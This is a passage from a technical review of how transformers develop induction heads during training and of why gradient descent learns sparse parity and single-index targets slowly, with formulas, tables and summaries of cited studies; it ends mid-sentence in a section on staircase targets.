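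Accuracy first levelled off at 30 to 40 percent, while the network ignored the examples and chose among the labels that the item had in the three tasks. At the second plateau, about 75 percent, the network also used the labels in the input but not the items they belonged to. Accuracy reached 100 percent once the first layer combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer used the combined pairs.

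A simpler version with two tasks shows why labels alone help. Each item then has two possible answers, and no two items in a task share a label. If one of the possible answers appears among the examples, it belongs to another item, so the other answer must be right. With K classes and four examples this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), which gives an expected accuracy of

½ + 2/(K − 1).

The formula gives 79 percent for 8 classes and 56 percent for 32, and trained networks matched it closely. In the three-task version, networks with 128 or more classes skipped the middle phase. With that many classes, using the labels alone would have gained them very little.

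With only one task, training had a single phase. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because one head memorised while the other developed the full solution. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve does not rule out a sudden change in the circuit.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody has repeated the full set of clamping experiments on a large language model, and large models may build the circuit differently. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and with MLPs, the layers that process each token separately between attention layers. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and a later head attends to the position right after it. This circuit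 also has two stages, but the first passes on a position instead of the identity of the previous token.

Experiments on language models have instead changed the reward for having the circuit. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters but ignored its loss on the 31.7 percent of tokens that an induction circuit could predict. The usual sudden change did not occur. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever became strong at finding earlier matches, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

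The model still learned from examples in its input on tasks where the input did not contain the answer, such as naming a country's capital. This counts against Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis that induction heads carry out most in-context learning. The main comparison used one random start, but two more starts and a model with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

The experiments in *Patterning* (2026) trained a much smaller language model with either extra weight or no weight in the loss on tokens that fit the induction pattern. Şahin and colleagues report that such changes could speed up, delay or prevent the circuit's formation.

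Unlike supplying one part, supplying the whole skill reduces the number of induction heads a model develops. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in component that copies from the input. They copied better than ordinary models but developed only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models developed 13 to 15. More induction heads would have reduced the loss only a little further, because the built-in component already did most of the copying.

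Şahin and colleagues also supplied just the first part to an untrained model, by taking the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserting it into the same model at its random start. The best score for finding earlier matches, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is far below the score of a trained induction head, but the heads that responded most were among the five strongest at the end of ordinary training. Some heads seem to start with a slight tendency to match, which has little effect until the previous token's identity is available.

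## The order and timing of induction-head formation

The clamping experiments show which parts of an induction circuit delay one another, but not which part forms first or how long the whole circuit takes to form. In mathematical analyses of simplified transformers, the circuit forms from the output backwards, and attention to the previous token develops last. Language models trained on ordinary text seem to follow a different order, probably because previous-token heads have other uses in those models.

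### From 19 numbers to three

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Musat and colleagues analysed a lookup task similar to the Omniglot one. Each input lists N pairs of an item and a label, then repeats one of the items, and the network has to output that item's label. Items and labels are new random vectors in every input. Each pair also has its own random position vector. The item carries this vector unchanged and the label carries a fixed rearrangement of it, so a head can learn to attend from a label to the item just before it.

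Musat and colleagues studied a transformer that has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends what it retrieves to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different kinds of information never mix. If the vectors have D dimensions, the network has 28D² weights, but Musat and colleagues proved that training can change only 19 independent numbers if all weights start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over all possible inputs.

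The proof relies on symmetry. Applying the same rotation to all the items leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so the average gradient has no preferred direction. A block of weights that compares items must therefore act the same way in every direction, which leaves a single number to learn. Blocks that compare positions have two, because they can also include the fixed rearrangement.

In simulations, only three of the 19 numbers grew large:

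- α sets how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer.
- β sets how strongly the final item attends, in the second layer, to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ sets how strongly the output layer reproduces the label that the second layer found.

The numbers α, β and γ correspond to the three subcircuits that the clamping experiments identified. Training only these three gave almost the same curves, and the circuit formed slightly earlier, so the other 16 numbers do not help it form.

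Musat and colleagues then proved how long each of the three takes to pass ½. They assumed that all input vectors are at right angles and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. γ emerges first, after a time proportional to N. β and then α follow, both after times that grow like N². Doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles the time the output weight takes to emerge and quadruples the time for the complete circuit. In simulations, the emergence times grew as predicted.

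### A faint signal starts the chain

The circuit can learn from a start at zero because an attention head always divides a total attention of 1 among the tokens it can see. With all scores at zero, the head attends to every token equally and returns their average. If the circuit were instead a simple product of three factors that all started at zero, gradient descent could never change them.

For the final item, this average covers about 2N tokens, one of which is the correct label. Reproducing the average is slightly better than outputting zero. For large N, the loss while attention remains untrained is about

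L ≈ 1 − γ/N + γ²/(2N),

so the push on γ is (1 − γ)/N, and γ reaches ½ after about 0.7N units of time. The loss hardly reveals this progress. With 50 pairs, raising γ all the way to 1 lowers the loss by only 1 percent.

Once the output layer works, attending to the correct label in the second layer reduces the loss. To identify that label, the second layer needs information there about the item the label belongs to. The untrained first layer supplies a little, because it gives each label the average of all tokens up to that point, in which the label's own item has a weight of order 1/N. Averages at earlier labels don't include the correct label's item, and those at later labels cover more tokens, so the item has more weight at the correct label than at any other. But a small change to one attention score also shifts only about 1/N of the attention. These two factors multiply, so the gradient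 for β is of order 1/N².

The first layer receives a strong gradient for attending to the right item only after β and γ have both grown. α then rises quickly, but its emergence time still grows like N² because it emerges only after β.

### Sparse attention

The same kind of leak appears in a simpler model, for which *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) derives an explicit waiting time. Attention is sparse when a head needs only a few of the tokens it can see. In the paper's task, each input has T random d-dimensional tokens, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last token. The model has to learn both the function and where to attend.

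Two quantities describe its progress. One is w, the extent to which the weights match the correct function, and the other is g, the gap between the last token's attention score and the others. Both start at zero, and at first they follow

dw/dt ≈ (1 + g)/(T√d),

dg/dt ≈ w/(T√d).

The equation for w contains a small constant push because even untrained attention gives the last token a share of 1/T. The gap g receives no push until w has grown, after which each speeds up the other. The time needed to remove a fraction ε of the initial loss is about

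½ T√d ln(εT√d).

Doubling the sequence length T therefore makes the plateau slightly more than twice as long, as does quadrupling the dimension d. In simulations, the plateau's length grew as T^0.99 and d^0.49, almost exactly matching the exponents of 1 and 1/2 in the leading factor.

Repetition shortens the plateau in two ways. If the relevant token appears R times in the input, untrained attention already gives it a share of R/T, so the plateau is about R times shorter. Repetition across inputs helps too. Suppose that the relevant token is the same special token in a fraction p of inputs. The model soon learns the correct output for that token, which gives attention a useful gradient, and better attention then helps the model learn the rest of the function. The plateau becomes shorter by a factor of about

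√(p²d + (1 − p)²).

With 256 dimensions and p = 0.1, this factor is 1.8.

Ordinary two-layer transformers trained with Adam on a more realistic version showed the same trends but with different exponents, 0.80 for sequence length and 1.29 for dimension. The formula is a guide to what causes the delay, but its exact exponents do not carry over to other architectures and optimisers.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on a lookup task that requires an induction circuit. The length of the plateau grew as the 0.79th power of the vocabulary size and the 2.25th power of the number of pairs, so doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times longer. The growth with the number of pairs is close to the N² growth that Musat and colleagues proved for their simpler network. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this exponent is high because two sparse attention patterns have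 to develop together. The loss dropped only once, and both patterns formed at about the same time. This is compatible with the layers learning in a fixed order if the first layer follows the second as quickly as the theory predicts.

Repeating the relevant item within an input made the circuit emerge up to four times as fast, and repeating some items more often across inputs made it emerge up to twice as fast. But with too much repetition, the networks learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value in the input, and did worse on inputs without repetition.

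### Other analyses of the order

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (*Birth of a Transformer*, 2023) also found that learning proceeds from the output backwards. The second layer's output matrix learned the right associations even while its attention stayed random. When they prevented this matrix from learning first, the key and query matrices learned nothing. When they trained everything together, the network learned general bigram statistics (which token usually follows which) before it formed an induction head.

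In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues generated each sequence from a different Markov chain, a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The network had to estimate the table from the sequence. It first gave every symbol equal probability, then favoured symbols that were common in the sequence, and finally favoured those that had often followed the current symbol. The last strategy requires an induction head. In a simplified version, the network can learn the solution in two steps of gradient descent. The first step aligns the second layer, and the next, which uses harder examples, makes the network attend to the previous position.

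Some proofs cannot establish the order in which the layers learn because they assume the layers are trained separately. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved that two-layer transformers can learn to predict Markov chains from context, but Musat and colleagues point out that this proof uses a special staged training procedure. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Implement Induction Heads*, trained the first layer until it supplied the previous token, then froze it and trained the second. Their analysis shows how long the second layer takes to learn once the first layer is trained.

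In one analysis, the target has two parts. One copies the token two places before the current one, which requires only attention to a fixed position, and the other requires an induction head. The network learns the fixed-position part first, removing at least 99 percent of its loss while at least 99 percent of the induction loss remains. The loss then plateaus for a time proportional to L ln(1/σ), where L is the sequence length and σ is the starting size of the weights.

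The logarithm comes from the product of query and key weights, which both start small, as in the two-factor model. Attention to a fixed position depends on a single number, so it has no such delay. The factor L appears because the induction part contributes only about 1/L as much to the initial loss. Wang and colleagues therefore found a plateau that grows in proportion to the length of the input, whereas Musat and colleagues found one that grows with the square of the length. One likely reason for the difference is that the second layer in Wang and colleagues' model receives a finished copy of the previous token, while in Musat and colleagues' model it first receives only a trace of that token, of order 1/N.

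### Why previous-token heads form earlier in natural text

Hoogland and colleagues followed a language model through training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). In the first 900 steps, the model learned bigram statistics. From then until about step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three or four tokens, and some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token. Previous-token heads formed in the next stage, and induction heads formed in the stage after that. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the same stages.

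This reverses the order that Musat and colleagues proved for a task in which all items and labels are random and only the final answer counts towards the loss. In that task, attention to the previous token is of little use until matching and output both work. In ordinary text, however, a previous-token head can lower the loss before an induction head exists. For example, "as" is much more likely to follow "well" if the word before "well" was also "as".

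Wang and colleagues make a related point about their choice of task, which is that a first layer that supplies the previous token can already support predictions from the last one or two tokens, so a network should learn to make those predictions before it forms an induction head. The results of Bietti and colleagues also fit this explanation. Bigram statistics depend only on the current token, so attending to the previous one does not help a network learn them, and the order remained backwards.

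The evidence for this explanation comes from comparing different tasks and models, not from an experiment that removes the other uses of previous-token heads from natural text. The stages in Hoogland and colleagues' model also don't show whether matching or copying developed first within the induction head. During the second stage, the heads that later formed the circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions changed measurably. So a head can start to develop well before it has a clear attention pattern.

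### Predicting when induction heads emerge

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula that uses only two training settings to predict when induction heads emerge in a language model. They fitted it to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. To detect induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how much each head, at each token in the second copy, attended to the token that followed it in the first copy. They defined emergence as the point where this score began to rise.

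If B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is the context length in tokens, the predicted number of training steps is

U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62).

For a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. A batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens requires about 2,800 steps but only 46 million tokens. Larger batches and longer contexts therefore reduce the number of steps but increase the number of tokens. Model size made no significant difference once the formula included B and C.

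Predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates how well the formula predicts, because both numbers include the known quantity B × C, which varied enormously between models. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of steps for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation. The exponents are also somewhat uncertain. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three random starts each, the average exponent for batch size was 0.47 instead of 0.37.

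With a fixed amount of training text, induction heads appeared in fewer steps as batch size increased, but the final model was not always better. The final loss fell as batches grew to 64 sequences, but was higher for larger batches.

### Context length and repetition in real text

Longer inputs made the circuit form later in Zucchet and colleagues' lookup task but earlier in language models. Part of this difference comes from measuring training in steps. When Aoyama and colleagues counted tokens instead, longer contexts delayed induction heads in language models too. The tasks also differ, because a lookup input provides one answer to learn from regardless of its length, while a language model learns from its prediction at every token. Longer passages also contain more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these advantages eventually level off, after which the difficulty of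 searching a longer context has the larger effect. Induction heads appeared later in some of their runs with very long contexts, though the cause is unclear.

Changing the share of passages that contained a repeated pair did not significantly affect when induction heads emerged, but with more repetition the attention score rose faster and reached a higher level. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where over 95 percent of passages had no repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

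Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled two properties. Frequency is how often a token has already appeared in the context, and reliability is how often the same token follows it again. Induction heads failed to form when either was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. An induction head predicts that whatever followed a token before will follow it again, so its predictions are often wrong when reliability is low. The models formed induction heads with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the two values swapped, even though both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs.

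### Gradual accumulation and sudden change

No special batch of text seems to trigger the formation of induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared suddenly. Influential examples from before or after the transition also promoted induction heads when the researchers inserted them during the transition. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the examples in that period. These results would be expected if progress accumulates throughout the plateau.

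In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer whose only task is to copy the previous token. They calculated which attention pattern best balances fitting the data against keeping the weights small. With ordinary softmax attention, the best pattern jumps from equal attention to copying once there are enough training sequences. The required number grows roughly as L(ln L)² with sequence length L. Networks trained with Adam closely matched the prediction, jumping at about 300 sequences in the main experiment. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, copying emerged gradually.

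Lavie and colleagues' result suggests that previous-token copying can appear abruptly even when a network trains on it directly. None of the clamping experiments isolated this kind of copying. But the theory describes the best solution for a given amount of data, not how long gradient descent takes to find it, so a jump between training sets of different sizes doesn't have to appear as a sudden drop within a single run.

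## Sparse parity and the cost of learning it by gradient descent

The parts of an induction circuit can have other uses in natural text, which makes it hard to tell how long they would take to form if they were useful only together. Sparse parity, the task of telling whether an odd or even number of k particular bits out of n are on, avoids this problem. The bits are random, and the network has to learn from examples which k of them matter. Researchers can count the possible sets of k bits, so they can prove how much work certain kinds of learner need.

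### A task with no partial credit

With three hidden bits, there are eight cases:

| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | even |
| off | off | on | odd |
| off | on | off | odd |
| off | on | on | even |
| on | off | off | odd |
| on | off | on | even |
| on | on | off | even |
| on | on | on | odd |

Bit 1 is on in the last four rows, two of which are odd and two even. Bits 1 and 2 are both on in the last two rows, one even and one odd. Any other choice of one or two bits gives the same equal split. Because a learner has to find all k bits at once, theorists call the task a leap of k.

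Among 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three and 15,890,700 possible sets of six. Identifying the right one takes very few examples, because a wrong set matches each label half the time. After 40 random examples, the chance that any wrong set of six still fits is below 1 in 60,000. The difficulty is finding the right set without checking millions of them.

### Why averages reveal so little

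In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model, in which a learner has access to the data only through averages. In each query, the learner chooses a function of the input x and label y, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within some error τ.

Parity is hard for these learners because a query may rule out only a few of the possible hidden sets. If −1 stands for a bit that is on and +1 for a bit that is off, the label y is the product of the hidden bits, and any query has the form g(x) + y h(x). The average of g is the same for every hidden set. The average of y h(x) is the correlation between h and the hidden parity. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so the squares of h's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² sets can therefore have a correlation larger than τ in absolute value. For all the others, the average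 of g is an acceptable reply, so the query does not distinguish between them.

A learner that makes T queries therefore needs T/τ² to be about as large as the number of candidate sets, which grows like nᵏ for fixed k. With τ = 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 sets. Finding three bits among 50 then takes about 196 queries, and finding six takes about 159,000.

Each entry of a gradient is also an average over examples, so similar limits apply to gradient descent. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that, for M uncorrelated targets and a given setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/M, where G bounds the typical size of the gradient of the network's output. This holds for any architecture. For three hidden bits among 50, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger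 than G/140, and for six, about G/4,000.

In their experiment, the hidden set could be any subset of the input bits. With about 30 bits, and so about a billion possible subsets, a two-layer network did no better than chance in a reasonable time. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result to any class of almost pairwise independent targets, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned.

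### An easy problem for a different algorithm

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden bits quickly. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is one of the hidden bits and 0 otherwise. The label is then

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ (modulo 2),

so each example is a linear equation in the unknown s. Adding two equations gives another valid equation, and the algorithm combines them until each contains a single unknown. It needs about n examples and on the order of n³ operations, however many bits are hidden. The examples therefore contain all the necessary information in a usable form, and the difficulty comes from learning through averages.

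This method depends on exact labels. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the sum of 25 labels is right only 50.2 percent of the time. Researchers believe that with noisy labels, every algorithm needs time that grows like n to a power proportional to k, and some cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

Gradient descent could in principle use the same shortcut, because minibatch training computes gradients from individual examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from such gradients, so the result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does not prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) must fail. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), SGD can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples if its gradients are precise enough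 for the batch size, but with coarser gradients and large enough batches it can do no more than a statistical query learner. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) proves a lower bound for minibatch training that rounds each example's gradient to a limited number of bits.

The simulations need specially designed networks, and ordinary ones do not seem to learn Gaussian elimination. Barak and colleagues flipped 49 percent of the labels at random, and a standard two-layer network still learned which 3 of 50 bits mattered.

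### Ordinary networks come close to the limit

Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with wave-like activation functions, small transformers, and networks that multiply k linear functions together. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, and the parity depended on two, three or four of them. With a suitable learning rate, every architecture reached 100 percent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Most did so with any batch size from 1 to 1,024, but the transformers and the narrowest two-layer networks needed batches of at least 16.

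On these small problems, training time grew roughly like n to a power proportional to k, as the lower bound suggests. The exponent increased for larger n, so the networks do not stay this close to the limit indefinitely. In most runs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

Several results suggest that the network doesn't wander at random until it happens to find the right bits, although that could also produce such a curve. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Runs from the same starting weights also finished at similar times even when they saw different examples. A random search through the weights should take time exponential in n, because a random start is extremely unlikely to resemble any particular sparse parity. Adding neurons should shorten a random search in proportion to their number, but when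 Barak and colleagues tried up to 3 million neurons, training got no faster beyond a certain width.

During the plateau, the weights on the hidden bits gradually grew, and the loss began to fall only once they were larger than all the others. Barak and colleagues also tracked the furthest any weight had moved from its starting value. Even while the loss was flat, this distance clearly differed from the distance when training on random labels.

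### The Fourier gap

The hidden weights grow because the gradient is slightly larger on them from the start. Consider a neuron that outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Every weight starts at 1, and the loss is −y times the output. Gradient descent then pushes weight i by an amount proportional to the average of

y xᵢ [x₁ + … + xₙ > 0],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If bit i is one of the hidden bits, it appears twice in y xᵢ and cancels, because xᵢ² = 1. This leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The bracket is a majority vote over all the bits, and when k is small compared with n, such a vote correlates more strongly with a product of k − 1 bits than with one of k + 1. The push is therefore larger on the hidden bits. Barak and colleagues call this difference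 a Fourier gap, after the Fourier coefficients that measure such correlations.

For 51 input bits, the exact formula for majority votes gives these values:

| Hidden bits | Size of push on a hidden bit | Size of push on another bit | Examples needed for the signal to equal the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 93 million |

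The number of examples grows like nᵏ⁻¹. For odd k, an evenly balanced vote gives no signal, so the neuron also needs a bias, a constant it adds to its input.

This evidence can accumulate over many small batches. Each weight then follows a random walk, with a slight drift if its bit is one of the hidden ones. Over t steps, the total drift grows in proportion to t and the noise only in proportion to √t, so the drift eventually exceeds the noise. This argument treats the gradient as constant, although it changes as the weights move. Barak and colleagues suspect that these changes explain why training scales worse for larger n.

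The proof for standard two-layer networks covers starting weights of ±1 and batches of about nᵏ examples, which are large enough to reveal the hidden bits in a single step. For other random starting weights, numerical calculations on small problems often gave a gap of similar size. In a neuron with a sine activation function, the gap grew during training, which the theory does not explain.

A simpler network makes it possible to analyse training with small batches. It multiplies k linear functions, each of which takes a separate subset of the bits as input. The average gradient on each hidden weight is the product of the other hidden weights, as in the product model with k factors. Under gradient flow with k ≥ 3, the error stays above 49 percent for almost all the time before the network solves the task.

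The one exception to the usual plateau was in networks with 1,000 neurons and the activation function zᵏ, where the error fell steadily from the beginning when batches were large. Even a task with no partial credit can therefore have a smooth learning curve if the network is wide enough and has the right activation function.

### Fewer steps with much larger batches

Barak and colleagues' proof for standard networks requires about nᵏ⁺¹ examples in total. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about nᵏ⁻¹ with a version of sign SGD, which replaces each gradient entry with its sign. Their version sets entries whose magnitude is below a threshold to zero.

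Their two-layer network also uses the activation function zᵏ and starts with weights of ±1. For irrelevant bits, the average gradient is exactly zero. For a hidden bit, it is proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on the other hidden bits, so it vanishes as those weights shrink. Using only the gradient's sign prevents small gradients from producing small steps. About half of the neurons start with signs that suit their output weight, and these neurons keep their weights on the hidden bits. Weight decay shrinks all the other weights, and about k log n steps are enough.

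Each batch needs about nᵏ⁻¹ examples to show the correct signs. For 50 bits, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 2,500 examples when three bits are hidden and 312 million when six are. Every example supplies n gradient entries per neuron, so the total number of queries is about nᵏ, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The plateau almost disappears when training is measured in steps, but remains when it is measured in examples.

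Kou and colleagues' proof requires an activation function matched to k, and they warn that sign SGD may work less well when the data come in an unfamiliar coordinate system. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that theorists conjecture ordinary online training needs at least about nᵏ⁻¹ steps for fully connected networks of fixed size with rotationally symmetric random initialization.

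### When almost every bit matters

If all n bits matter, there is only one possible set, so counting candidates gives no lower bound, but networks often fail to learn this task too. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) showed that the outcome can depend on the starting weights. A two-layer network with random ±1 starting weights learns the parity of all n bits in a number of steps polynomial in n. With Gaussian starting weights and some noise in the gradients, the same kind of network does essentially no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

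Weights of ±1 work because each product wᵢxᵢ is then also ±1. A neuron's total input determines how many of these products are −1, and whether that count is odd or even gives the parity of the inputs, apart from a flip that is the same for every input. The first layer has therefore almost solved the task before training begins. With Gaussian weights, inputs of odd and even parity produce overlapping totals. Adding random changes of up to about 1/n to the ±1 weights does not prevent learning.

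The proof of failure compares the gradient from the true labels with the gradient from random labels. If the two are almost identical at the start, training with noisy gradients cannot distinguish the tasks. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a similar failure for any fixed parity of enough bits. Unless training time or network size is exponential in the number of hidden bits, the loss improves by only an exponentially small amount. With typical starting weights, the theorem applies only to parities of several hundred bits, but training on random parities already stalls at around 30.

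### What width, batch size and repeated data can change

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, combined the costs of gradient-based learning in a single bound. Suppose a network has r weights and trains for T steps, with worst-case errors of up to τ in each gradient entry. If

rT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of candidate sets, then for at least one parity the network has a probability of at most δ of learning anything about the target. Reaching a precision of τ takes about 1/τ² examples. A learner can therefore compensate for a small network, a short run or a small dataset with more of something else, or it can rely on luck. For example, the bound allows a network of size nᵏᐟ² to learn from nᵏᐟ² examples.

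Larger batches reduce the noise in each step, so training can take fewer steps, but it may still need as many examples in total. Extra neurons help only if they respond differently to the inputs. When all weights start at ±1, every neuron's average gradient has the same size on a given bit, so adding neurons does not strengthen the signal.

Edelman and colleagues made the neurons differ by giving each one only s nonzero starting weights. A neuron whose s starting inputs happen to include all the hidden bits has fewer irrelevant bits among them, and a wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron. According to their theorem, with three hidden bits among 50, reducing s from 50 to 10 cuts the required number of examples by a factor of 25 but increases the required width by a factor of 125, ignoring constants. Wide networks with sparse starting weights also did better on real tabular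 data, sometimes outperforming tuned random forests, a standard method for such data.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measured width by the number of meaningfully different functions the neurons compute. They found that, for networks with nonnegative starting weights, this effective width times the number of examples must be about nᵏ⁻¹, up to logarithmic factors. The conversion from gradient precision to number of examples is approximate, because it assumes that the neurons change little while evidence accumulates. Small experiments with three hidden bits among 5 to 11 were consistent with the prediction. Beyond a certain effective width, networks fitted the training data sooner but did not answer new examples correctly any sooner.

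Repeating data reduces the number of distinct examples a network needs. Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons repeatedly on the same dataset. With a large dataset, it learned the parity much as it did from fresh examples. With less data, it first memorised the examples and began to answer new ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. With too little data, it never learned the parity. Weight decay allowed the network to succeed with smaller datasets, but too much weight decay prevented it from learning. Edelman and colleagues' bound also applies to repeated data, so a smaller dataset still requires more steps, a larger network or more luck.

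All these results are for inputs that are independent random strings. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) instead uses a random walk, in which successive inputs differ in a single bit. If flipping that bit changes the label, the bit must be one of the hidden ones. With a suitable loss, SGD on a two-layer network can learn the parity from about n log k examples, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The old barrier remains for large batches with standard losses that treat each example separately. However, experiments suggest that SGD with small batches can sometimes exploit the order of the inputs even with squared-error loss.

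## Targets that can be learned one step at a time: information exponent, leap and staircase

When a network learns sparse parity, finding only some of the hidden bits doesn't lower its loss. For many other targets it does, so the network can find a few relevant inputs and use them to find more. The time this takes depends mainly on the largest number of inputs it has to find at once. In the simplest version of the theory, the target depends on a single hidden direction, and the strength of the first signal determines how long the loss plateaus.

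### A single hidden direction

Suppose each input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers and its label is f(θ·x), where θ is a hidden direction of length 1. Theorists call this a single-index target. The learner is one neuron that already computes the right function f but starts with random weights w, also of length 1. Training has to turn w towards θ, and the overlap m = w·θ measures progress. At a random start, m is typically about 1/√d.

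The first signal depends on how f breaks down into Hermite polynomials: z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on. When z is Gaussian, these are uncorrelated with one another, and f is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. If uⱼ is the weight on the polynomial of degree j, scaled to have variance 1, the average squared error is

L(m) = constant − 2(u₁²m + u₂²m² + u₃²m³ + …).

The information exponent k is the lowest degree whose weight is not zero. Because m starts out tiny, the lowest power dominates, and the push on m is about

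−dL/dm ≈ 2k uₖ² mᵏ⁻¹.

Apart from the constant in front, this is the equation for a product of k equal factors that each start at 1/√d. The wait therefore grows like ln d for k = 2 and like d^(k/2−1) for k ≥ 3.

In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the information exponent k and worked out how many examples online SGD needs when each step uses a fresh example. With a learning rate of δ/d, the signal changes the overlap m by about (δ/d)mᵏ⁻¹ per step, so for k ≥ 3 the neuron needs about dᵏᐟ²/δ steps. Each step also changes m at random by about δ/d, and over T steps these random changes add up to about δ√T/d. To keep that total smaller than the initial overlap of 1/√d, the learning rate must shrink as d grows. The largest δ that works is about d^(1−k/2), so training takes about dᵏ⁻¹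 steps.

| Information exponent | Examples of f(z) | Examples needed | In 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, z³, ReLU | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | d ln d | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1 billion |

These figures omit constants and some logarithmic factors. They also show how much a small change to the target can matter. The function z³ has exponent 1 because it contains 3z, and subtracting 3z removes that easy first signal.

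For k ≥ 2, the neuron needs almost all of the examples to reach a noticeable overlap. It then needs only about d more, whatever the exponent. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, runs on z³ − 3z converged quickly when they started at an overlap of 0.5, while runs from random starts used most of their 90 million examples to move the overlap away from zero.

The theorem assumes that the overlap starts positive. With an odd exponent of 3 or more, a negative overlap shrinks towards zero and the neuron slows down there, like a product of factors with the wrong sign. If the neuron computes g instead of f, the signal at degree j is proportional to the product of the two functions' weights at that degree. A neuron that computes z therefore gets no signal from a target of z² − 1.

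Ben Arous and colleagues rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, which ordinary training does not do. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that unmodified SGD also needs at least about d^max(k−1, 1) examples, for a broad set of networks. While the overlap is small, the gradient is nearly all noise and the weights move much like a random walk that favours no direction, so the overlap stays near 1/√d for a long time. Their proof assumes that rare, very large gradients do not dominate training. Unlike an SQ bound, it assumes no noise beyond that from sampling the examples.

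### Staircases and leaps

When the target depends on several inputs, the first signal no longer determines the whole training time. Suppose the inputs are random bits, each −1 or 1. Any function of them is a weighted sum of products such as x₁x₂x₃, each of which is the parity of its bits. A target has the staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, used a stricter definition, in which every product of two or more inputs must contain another term of the target with exactly one input fewer. They trained a five-layer network on 30 bits. It failed to learn the product of ten bits, but easily learned the staircase

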